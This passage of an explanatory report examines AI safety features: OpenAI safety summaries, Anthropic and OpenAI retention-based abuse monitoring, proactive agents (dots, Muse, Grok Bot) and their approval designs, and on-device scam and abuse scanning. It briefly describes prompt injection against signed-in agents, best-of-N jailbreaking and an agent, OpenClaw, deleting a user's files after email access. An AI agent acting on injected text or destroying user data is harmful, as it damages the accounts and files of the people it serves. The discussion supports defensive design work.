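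How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each flag leads to. Eleven unnecessary hotline suggestions for each one that reaches a suicidal person may be acceptable, but the same ratio would be alarming if each flag led to a police visit. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and gave no breakdown. The May post does not connect safety summaries with such referrals. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could include the false-alarm figures.

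### Notes that users cannot see

A user who suspects that ChatGPT has written a mistaken safety summary has no obvious way to check. OpenAI's current help pages describe no setting for viewing, correcting or deleting these summaries, and its *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists no switch for turning them off. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations for safety even in a temporary chat. OpenAI does not explain whether a temporary chat can itself lead to a summary, or whether deleting a chat also deletes any summary of it.

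OpenAI has reasonable grounds for withholding some of this control. Someone planning violence could delete the note before asking the next question, and a person in crisis might find it upsetting to read a description of themselves as a suicide risk. These are reasons not to let people delete notes at will, but OpenAI could still publish how long it keeps them and let people challenge one through a human reviewer. Without such a process, someone ChatGPT has misunderstood may notice only that its answers have become more guarded.

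OpenAI has since extended its use of earlier chats. On 30 October, it announced that if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is also working to apply these stricter limits to people it predicts are under 18, even if their chats contain no such signs. An adult mistaken for a minor could then face limits meant for people who may be violent.

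In May, OpenAI also said it may explore using similar methods for biology and cyber safety in the future, "with careful safeguards in place". The argument about scattered warning signs would apply there too, but false alarms would affect different people. Security researchers look for weaknesses in software as part of their job, and many biologists work with dangerous organisms, so their ordinary questions can resemble preparations for an attack.

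### Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers

AI companies were already looking for cyberattacks spread over many requests, but this conflicted with their promise to business customers not to keep their data. Under this promise, called zero data retention, the company does not keep prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms value this because they handle other people's confidential information.

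Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's first example of the threat is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The other examples are state espionage and data extortion. Attackers may also use several accounts or a customer's stolen login details, so Anthropic argues that it has to compare activity across accounts as well as over time.

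By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

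The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for stopping attacks that span many requests. Anthropic's acceptance of these losses suggests that it is probably sincere about the danger, but it still needs to show how many attacks the stored data has exposed, and it gives no figure in its explanation of the rule.

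### Private Safety Processing and the customer's own storage

OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to find the same patterns while keeping its promise of zero retention. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may point to an attack.

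OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the customer's content on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff do not see the content unless the customer shares it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

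A day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Optionally in the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
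| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who reviews flagged content | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

Sending alerts to the customer works well when a criminal has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to know and can check quickly, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's version suits that case better because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong. But OpenAI cannot tell from a category and a severity score whether the alarm is false. A security firm whose normal work resembles an attack might therefore have to show OpenAI confidential material to get a decision reversed. When attacks are rare, many of the customers in that position would be innocent.

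"Zero retention" also means less here than it may seem to. As the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system cannot detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Under both new systems somebody still stores the conversations, and the main change is who holds them. This matters because a company can't hand over or leak what it does not have. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, customers with zero retention were unaffected, according to OpenAI. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

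The same article distinguishes between data that employees cannot see and data that a company's software cannot read. Software from OpenAI or Anthropic has to read the conversations to find patterns in them. Customers therefore need to know what the software looks for, what it sends back, and whether the company can change either without telling them. Changing what it looks for could easily lead to function creep, because the customer would already be storing the data.

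Existing tools could make some of this checkable. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify what software a distant machine is running. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

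OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, but does not appear to have published it by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that, until the paper is published, outsiders cannot check the central claim that the system finds patterns without exposing content to OpenAI's staff.

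Anthropic's 30-day retention rule was still the default in November. But while its new system rolls out, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal business, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic still checks individual requests, but it had argued that these checks were not enough for the most sophisticated attacks. The exception suggests that it considers the risk tolerable, at least for a while, for approved customers.

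Private Safety Processing does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, so people who use the chatbot to talk about suicide or a violent relationship cannot hold the keys to their own conversations. Some of its other protections would be easier to extend to them. OpenAI gives businesses the full alert and a way to appeal. It could similarly tell consumers about a safety summary once the immediate danger had passed and let them dispute its contents.

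## Agents that act before they are asked

A safety summary changes how ChatGPT answers a later message, but the user still has to send that message. A proactive agent is an AI system that starts tasks or sends alerts without a specific request. Companies present a few of these systems purely as protection, such as one that alerts a friend when someone may be suicidal. They sell most of the others as conveniences and say that users are protected because they stay in control. As with age prediction, those controls mostly limit risks that the new capability introduces.

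### What an agent reads, decides and does

OpenAI launched its proactive agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects apps such as email, and defines what it can do on its own. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal.

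The warning in that example gives the user a little protection, since it could stop someone from overpaying. The table shows how much of the agent is needed to produce the warning.

| Part of the agent | What a dot can do | What a warning about the bill needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read connected apps and browse the web | Access to the bills |
| Trigger | Look for ways to help in the background | The arrival of a new bill |
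| Decision | Judge what would be useful, with a separate check before it acts | A comparison with earlier bills |
| Action | Text the user, prepare documents, sign in to websites, make purchases | A message to the user |
| Approval | Ask the user before some actions | None, because the warning changes nothing |

A user could switch off purchases, website sign-ins and outgoing email and still get the warning. The dot could also compare prices on public websites, though the user would have to change providers themselves. But the dot would need access to the bills to give the warning.

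ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps offer roughly this choice. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without asking but requires approval before it changes anything. Under the stricter "Always ask", ChatGPT would need permission to read each bill, so it couldn't give an unprompted warning. These settings vary by type of action, not by subject, so someone who only wants help with bills may still have to give ChatGPT access to a whole mailbox.

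OpenAI's earlier products were narrower. ChatGPT Pulse, from 2025, prepared research for the user each day without being asked. VentureBeat reported that users could guide what it covered, and that each edition was available only for that day unless saved as a chat. ChatGPT agent, also from 2025, could carry out tasks on websites, but OpenAI launched it with memory disabled. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists this as one of the product's safety measures. Dots act on websites, remember what matters to the user and look for work unprompted, so a mistake in what a dot remembers can now lead to an action nobody requested.

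### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's self-harm alerts are much closer to pure protection. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to talk to that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.

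A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and ChatGPT sends the notification only if they also think the danger may be serious. The feature extends an older system that alerts parents, which OpenAI describes in a note reposted by Devicebase.

| | Trusted contact | Parental alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told | One adult chosen by the user | A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's |
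| What they learn | That self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way | The information needed to support the teenager's safety |
| What stays private | All chat details and transcripts | The teenager's conversations, except in rare cases of serious risk |
| Human review | Before every notification | Trained reviewers help to detect the risk |

The limit on what a trusted contact learns is clearer than the limit on what parents learn. The "information needed" for safety could mean a general warning or a specific account of what a teenager wrote, and parents might be the wrong people to receive either if the teenager fears them. For an adult, the main loss of privacy may be to OpenAI's reviewers, who examine the situation, while the contact hears about it only in general terms.

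Human review can remove many of the false alarms that are unavoidable when danger is rare. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 90 dangerous conversations and 999 safe ones. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real cases, contacts would receive about 86 justified notifications and 50 unjustified ones, a large improvement over the detector alone. These review rates are assumptions, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't include real ones.

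Reviewers cannot help with a danger that the system never flags. This is a serious weakness, given that parental alerts failed the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. OpenAI aims to finish reviews in under an hour, which could also be too slow for someone in immediate danger. It continues to direct people to crisis hotlines and emergency services.

A narrower version of Trusted Contact would stop at the feature's existing first step, in which ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and discloses nothing to anyone. The notification adds protection for people who would not follow that suggestion, and OpenAI has not published how many people that is. Its post quotes Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, on the protective effect of social connection. The quote is good support for encouraging people to talk to each other, but weaker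 support for an automated message, which might lead to a helpful conversation or make the user more guarded with ChatGPT.

OpenAI gives users far more control over Trusted Contact than over safety summaries. Users choose the contact, get a warning before the contact is notified, and can remove the contact at any time. Someone in a crisis could therefore turn off the protection just when they need it. OpenAI accepts that risk, perhaps because few people would nominate anyone if they couldn't change their minds. The feature also offers least to the most isolated people, who may have no one to nominate.

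### What one approval for a dot covers

OpenAI markets dots mainly as a convenience. It makes its claims about protecting users in a separate document published on launch day, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), where it promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". How much control this gives users depends on which decisions need their approval and how long an approval lasts.

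On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan and expanded what dots can do. They can now sign in to websites using ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Plus users in the United States also got access to Wallet, which completes purchases with their approval.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the AI model never sees the password when the login uses 1Password. This makes it harder for the password to leak, but a dot that is already signed in can use the account without it. Someone who approved a login to check a delivery date may not expect the dot to still have access to the shop account days later.

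The dot may also read website text written to mislead it, an attack called prompt injection. This exploits the same weakness that let words in a pasted email change what some assistants remembered. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. A misled dot could do real damage if it is signed in to a bank or a mailbox, but little if it can only read public pages.

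How OpenAI lets people communicate with a dot also affects this risk. When OpenAI introduced texting in October, a dot could exchange texts only with its user. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, which people can copy into a conversation. An email address could let the user forward a single bill and keep the rest of the mailbox private. It could also expose the dot to messages from strangers unless OpenAI limits who can write to it.

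OpenAI has made the defaults less cautious for large organisations. At launch, the release notes described dots for ChatGPT Enterprise as a beta that was off by default. By 2 December, OpenAI had turned them on by default on that plan and extended dots to personal accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which the September launch had left out.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz that dots were limited to the expensive Pro plan at first because they used so much computing power, and that a small launch would help OpenAI and users learn how people used them. OpenAI attributed the December expansion to improved efficiency. Greater efficiency explains how OpenAI could serve more users, but it doesn't make an agent's mistakes less frequent or less harmful.

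OpenAI's case for letting dots act unprompted is easy to understand, because people cannot ask for help with something they have not noticed. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. Dots find such opportunities through "proactive research", reading connected apps with read-only tools.

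The tester's experience shows that the design can work, but one success doesn't show how many useless or mistaken suggestions other users receive. The experience also supports a fairly limited agent, since the dot had to read without asking to notice the missing invoice but could leave the sending to the user.

Read-only access still affects bystanders. In August, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported that a Mac user could let ChatGPT search years of Apple Messages without permission from anyone else in those conversations. Privacy International had raised a similar objection to OpenAI's 2025 agent and its promise that "you're always in control", asking in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* what would happen to the data of a user's family or employer. An approval prompt does not address this concern, because it goes to the user, who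 has already chosen to share the messages.

### Meta's protective claims for Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Muse makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after people close the app. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta emphasizes safety more than OpenAI did when it announced the December expansion. Meta describes Muse as "safe, secure, private" and says no other agent provides the same protections.

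The central protection is Sentinel, an agent that runs on the same virtual machine (a software-based computer in Meta's cloud) as Muse but is isolated from it. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Nothing Muse does should reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. A separate check is better than relying on an agent to restrain itself, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge whether its next step is safe.

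Several of Meta's other claims are also accurate but cover less than a user might assume.

| Meta's claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods | Muse can still use them |
| Each person decides how much access Muse gets | Other people in an inbox or calendar do not decide |
| Conversations and data in the virtual machine do not go to Meta's ad systems | Meta can use queries to its models by default, unless the user opts out |
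| A future version will encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds | The version Meta launched does not have this protection |

The last two rows show why the word "private" needs explaining. Axios describes the virtual machine as private to each person, but it runs on Meta's infrastructure. In the launch post, Meta promised the encrypted version for later in the year and said that even Meta could not access it. Until a user has that version, their privacy depends on Meta's rules and the settings they choose.

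Meta's promise about advertising applies to Muse and may not cover the same data in other Meta products. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), an August report on a different Meta product, said the company's privacy policy allowed it to use shared data, including data from business Google accounts, to train AI and target ads. If a person connected the same account to both products, the same emails could therefore be subject to two sets of rules.

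Some of Muse's permissions are better than an on-off switch, because people can let it read their email without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Meta also shows users a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. The record of plans protects users more, because it gives them a chance to stop a mistake, while the record of past actions mainly helps them discover one.

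Muse can pay for purchases through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once and covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. These protections reduce the cost of some bad purchases, but they don't cover other mistakes, such as sending an embarrassing email. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, warned that agents could damage a person's reputation, leak medical information or empty a bank account with little input from the user.

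Tests before the launch found that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. "Occasionally" could mean one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand, so the finding is a reason to limit Muse's access but a poor measure of how dangerous Muse is. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported an accident with another agent, OpenClaw, which deleted files after being connected to Yue's email.

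Other companies don't have to honor a user's permission, either. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Someone could approve every step of a booking and still lose their Resy account, and none of Muse's settings would prevent it.

### Why companies want to ask for approval less often

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore asks before taking sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk tasks that were previously authorised.

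xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a similar system called Auto Review in its agent, Grok Bot. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that Auto Review is on by default and decides whether to let each action run or ask the user. Users can change some of these decisions with their own rules, but xAI's built-in safety checks always apply. In a group chat, only the person whose message the agent is answering can approve an action, and they cannot grant permanent permission.

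Meta also rates the risk of actions that AI agents take on its own computer infrastructure. A presentation published by @Scale (2026) describes classifiers, built on language models, that give each command a risk score and distinguish operations that only read data from those that delete it. Rating a technical command is easier than rating an email, whose risk depends on who will read it and what they already know.

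In ChatGPT, the "Allow low-risk actions" setting approves low-risk actions automatically, while others may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI says an action, such as sending a message or deleting a file, may need extra review if it could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Users can also select the setting from a prompt about a single action, which approves that action and future low-risk ones from the same connected account, so a person in a hurry could easily give lasting permission while trying to finish one task.

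OpenAI has kept a stricter default for workspace agents, which businesses set up in ChatGPT. Its *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that can change data require human approval by default, although an agent's author can alter this. So OpenAI evidently considers regular approval workable in some settings, despite the risk that people stop paying attention.

Whether automatic approval is safer than asking people about every action depends on how often each method lets a harmful action through. Neither Meta's launch post nor OpenAI's permissions page gives these rates for its product.

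Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user asked to approve all 1,000 might notice only one of the ten. An automatic check that flags eight of the harmful actions and 1% of the safe ones would leave the user about 18 to review. If the user reads those more carefully and rejects six of the eight harmful ones, four harmful actions go through, two because the check missed them and two because the user approved them.

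A third option is to remove access that the task does not need. If seven of the ten harmful actions involved sending email, and the task only required reading it, removing permission to send would prevent all seven.

| Design | Prompts | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 1,000 | 9 |
| Check automatically and ask about flagged actions | About 18 | 4 |
| Remove unneeded access, with no other check | 0 | 3 |
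| Remove unneeded access and check automatically | Fewer than 18 | About 1 |

Under these assumptions the companies' argument is correct, because automatic checking stops more harm than constant prompts and interrupts the user far less. But the result depends on how closely the user pays attention. A person who caught seven of the ten harmful actions when asked about every action would do better than the automatic system. That level of attention is plausible when supervising a short task, but much less so when the agent works all night.

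Removing access also stops the agent from doing useful work that requires it. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* describes the same trade-off, in which agents become more capable as people give them more access. A user who wants an agent to answer routine email has to let it send some. For that user, an automatic check may be the best available protection, and letting the agent write only to known contacts could limit the damage from its mistakes.

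The three methods also work well together. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving agents only the tools and access a task requires, and keeping human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes, and destructive operations. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* similarly suggests that users set explicit limits on purchases, deletions, and messages when they assign a task. Users must still foresee what could go wrong. A company could help by starting each new task with read-only access and asking for more when the agent needs it.

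## Protective features built to limit what the system can do

Read-only access protects people only if the company's software enforces it, and users can rarely check whether it does. A few protective features have limits that outsiders can test. One is Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that warns people about messages that look like scams. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began testing it in August 2026. *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams* (Williams, 2026) reports that a wider release began on 8 December in countries where English is widely spoken.

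Scam Alert expands WhatsApp's capabilities by adding software that reads and evaluates private messages. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a chat can decrypt the messages. Meta put the detector on the user's phone because the alternative was to weaken the encryption.

### From a stranger's message to a warning

Scam Alert stays off until the user turns it on. The phone then downloads a small machine-learning model that Meta trained on scams other users reported. The model checks the wording and structure of incoming messages from people not in the user's contacts.

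If a message looks like a scam, the user sees a warning that the sender cannot see. The December version also pauses the chat and shows where the sender appears to be and which groups the two people share. The user can then block and report the sender or mark the chat as trusted.

Meta promises in its design post that it receives no messages unless the user chooses to share them. Someone who marks a chat as trusted can also choose to help improve the model by sharing the last five messages they received.

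When Meta's Messenger detects a possible scam, it asks users whether they want to share recent messages for an AI review, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Rolls Out New Scam Alerts Across Facebook, WhatsApp, and Messenger*. WhatsApp also asks before sending anything, but its users can get the model's assessment without sharing the conversation.

### How outsiders can check Meta's promises

Ring's assurance that its dog search could not process human biometrics applied to its current software, which the company could change. Meta has made similar statements about Scam Alert but has also tried to make them testable.

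It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Researchers can run the same model on their own computers, give it scams, jokes and political messages, and see which ones it flags. This tests the promise that the model looks only for scams. Nobody can try every possible message, so a model that also reacted to one rare phrase might pass. Publishing the weights also helps scammers, who can reword a message until the model no longer flags it.

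Researchers also need to know that the published model is the one on people's phones. For each version, Meta computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a fingerprint of the whole package with a key that Meta does not hold. The signed fingerprint goes into a public log whose entries nobody can change or delete. WhatsApp checks the signature, the log and the downloaded files, and does not load a model that fails these checks. Cloudflare receives only the fingerprint, so its signature does not mean it has judged the model harmless.

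A public log could still contain a special model intended for one journalist. To prevent such targeting, WhatsApp requests models through a relay that hides the phone's internet address. It also uses anonymous credentials, which prove that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose it is. When Meta tests several versions, each phone picks one at random. Meta therefore cannot choose which user gets which model.

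Meta still wants to know how often warnings appear and whether people then trust or block the sender. Each phone adds up its own counts and sends them at random times to a system that uses confidential computing, so Meta cannot read them. Before sending them, the phone uses remote attestation to check that the system is running the approved software. The system combines counts from many phones, withholds results from groups that are too small, and adds random noise before Meta sees the totals.

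The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person. If *M* is the counting process, *D* and *D′* are two sets of data that differ by one person, and *S* is any set of possible results, the rule is:

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε at 3, the factor rises to about 20, so the protection is much weaker. Meta's design post doesn't give either value, but Meta says users will be able to see both in the app.

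Noise barely changes a large total. If phones showed 40,000 warnings in a day and the noise shifted the total by ten, Meta would still know roughly how many warnings were shown, but it could not tell whether a particular person had received one.

| Meta's promise | What outsiders can do | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model looks only for scams | Run it on messages of their own | That their tests did not miss a rare trigger |
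| Every model in use is public | Compare the model on a phone with the log | That future versions of WhatsApp keep the check |
| No user gets a special model | Inspect how the app requests and chooses models | That Meta and the relay do not combine their records |
| Messages stay on the phone | Examine the app and what it sends | That an update does not add automatic reporting |
| Meta sees only noisy totals | Compare the counting software with the published version | The protected hardware, whose guarantees Meta concedes are not absolute |

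Before the beta, Meta gave some outside researchers an early copy of the app to check for leaks and gave others the model's weights. As of August, it had promised some other steps but not yet taken them, including publishing the counting software and a detailed white paper about it. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp adds on-device scam detection without sending chats to Meta* points out that the guarantees depend on researchers being able to verify what Meta has built.

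### What the safeguards do not show about accuracy

All of this tests how Scam Alert handles data, but very little tests how well it protects people. KBY Technologies' *WhatsApp Scam Alert Is Rolling Out* points out that Meta published no detection or false-alarm rate with the December release. Researchers could use the weights to measure accuracy on messages they collect, but they would need a realistic sample of private conversations, which is hard to obtain.

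The limits also cause the model to miss some scams. Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) explains that the model checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts, so a scammer's messages from a friend's stolen account may trigger no warning. The hacker who stole the Canadian recruiter's Facebook account found victims among former colleagues this way. Checking contacts too would catch more of these scams, but the model would then read conversations with family and friends, where most of its warnings would probably be wrong.

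Meta's totals may also mislead the company. It plans to use users' reactions to estimate how many warnings are mistaken. But a victim who believes the scammer may mark the chat as trusted, which would look like a false alarm in the totals and stop further warnings in that chat.

### Google's two defaults

Google launched a similar feature earlier. In November 2024, it introduced Scam Detection for phone calls as a beta for English-speaking Pixel phone users in the United States (Google, 2024). A version for text messages followed in 2025.

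| | Text messages | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off |
| Contacts | Not checked | Not checked |
| Where the analysis runs | On the phone | On the phone |
| What can leave the phone | Sender details and recent messages, if the user reports the conversation | No audio or transcript |

Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains the difference by noting that phones already store messages, while the sound of a call normally isn't kept. That is a good reason to be more careful with calls. The phone also beeps at the start of a checked call and during it so the caller knows the feature is on, whereas WhatsApp doesn't notify strangers when it checks their messages.

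Turning message checks on by default protects people who would never look for the setting, including, perhaps, some of those most easily deceived by scammers. WhatsApp's opt-in design respects users' choice more but will probably protect fewer of these people. Google's default is easier to defend than one that sends messages to a server, because it processes them on the device.

It was somewhat unclear what data leaves the phone. The Stack found that Google's policy allowed it to briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages and use the resulting signals to train its spam detection. When asked, Google said that only messages users had flagged as scams went to its servers for training. If so, Google was doing less than its policy allowed and could do more later without changing the policy. Neither of its launch posts describes published model weights or a public log that would let outsiders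 check.

Google has offered more evidence of benefit than Meta, but most of it does not measure Scam Detection. Google paid Leviathan Security Group, a cybersecurity firm, to compare four smartphones in February 2025, and its Pixel 9 Pro scored highest for built-in security features and protection against fraud. But Leviathan counted only free features that were on by default, which excluded Scam Detection for calls. The evaluation probably also came too early to include Scam Detection for messages, because Google cited the result in the post that launched that version.

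In the same post, Google says its research and a survey of beta users show that these alerts have helped people avoid scams. This evidence is more relevant, but Google gives no figures and does not describe how it chose the users.

Google commissioned a later survey from the polling firm YouGov, covering 5,100 adults in the United States, Brazil and India who used a smartphone daily and had encountered an attempted scam on it. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. Google does not give the underlying percentages, which could be, for example, 19% and 12% or 79% and 50%.

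The survey also measured the wrong outcome for this feature. Scam Detection warns people about a text after it arrives, so it should not reduce the number of scam texts they receive. Android's spam filters might reduce it, but the totals could also depend on who buys each phone and how often scammers have their phone numbers. People who don't recognise a scam text will also report that they received none.

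The same announcement describes a narrower protection that works without analyzing the conversation. If someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, Android shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. The pause is meant to break the sense of urgency that scammers create.

Google says that the UK pilot helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. This is more useful evidence than the survey because ending a call can directly prevent harm. Google would still need to say how many people saw the warning and how many of the calls they ended were scams. The pause shows that a phone can do a lot with three simple facts about a call, but it cannot help a victim who never shares a screen.

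### Apple's plan to look for abuse images

Many security researchers object to scanning on a person's own device, even when the first use is good, because the scanner is a new capability and whoever controls it can make it look for something else. WhatsApp, for example, can download a new model without a new version of the app, which helps Meta keep up with scammers but also makes it easier to change what the scanner looks for.

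The best-known dispute over this began in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would search for known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would compute a fingerprint of it and compare that with fingerprints of images child-protection organisations had identified. Matches would go to human reviewers, who could disable the account and send evidence to law enforcement (giovanh, 2021, *Client CSAM scanning a disaster already*).

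Apple argued that this was more private than the usual method, in which a company scans everyone's photos on its own servers. Its reviewers would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match. The phone would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so people could avoid the check by not using iCloud for photos.

Apple also tried to prevent misuse of the list. The list could include an image only if organisations in at least two countries had supplied its fingerprint, so one government could not add an image through its own organisation. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that people could confirm every phone had the same list. It promised to refuse government requests to search for anything else.

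*Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (2021), a post on the University College London security blog Bentham's Gaze, called Apple's content-scanning system technically impressive and welcomed changes the company had made in response to criticism, but predicted that governments would ask Apple to search for other kinds of content. Apple could refuse a request, but it has to obey the laws of the countries where it sells phones or risk leaving them.

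Fourteen security researchers argue more generally in *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in October 2021, that scanning on people's devices can fail, that offenders can evade it, and that governments or attackers can abuse it. One of them, Schneier (2021), wrote in *Security Risks of Client-Side Scanning* that they had started work well before Apple's announcement and were criticising the idea in general. Apple's particular safeguards therefore answered only part of their argument.

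People could have used Apple's published fingerprint to confirm that everyone had the same list, but nobody could have told from the list whether an entry stood for an abuse image or a protest poster. Outsiders could not easily have checked the source pictures either, because possessing them is a crime. Researchers can test Scam Alert much more directly because scam messages are legal to collect.

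Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it adopted much of its critics' argument, telling a child-safety group that scanning private cloud storage would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider searches. But the system would probably have found some of the abuse images that people keep in iCloud.

### When the result goes only to the user

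Apple had announced a second feature on the same day in 2021. It would blur nude pictures in a child's Messages app and warn the child before showing them. It would also notify the parents if a child under 13 looked anyway. Critics objected that the notification could endanger a child with abusive parents. Apple released the feature that December without the notification. The software still examined pictures on the phone, but only the child saw the result.

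How much damage a mistake can do depends on who receives the result. If Scam Alert wrongly flags a new landlord, the user loses a few seconds and marks the chat as trusted. A mistake in Apple's photo search could have led a stranger to look at someone's private pictures, and if that person missed the error, the police could have become involved. The threshold of 30 matches made this unlikely for any one person, but Apple needed one that strict because the consequences were so serious.

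Who receives the results also affects how easily someone can turn the scanner against its user. Apple's system already had a channel for sending matches to the company, so someone could have made it search for other material just by adding entries to the list. If Meta gave Scam Alert a model that recognised political messages, the user would see warnings about those messages, and Meta would get only a noisy total. To identify the people involved, Meta would also have to add automatic reporting to the app, which researchers could look for.

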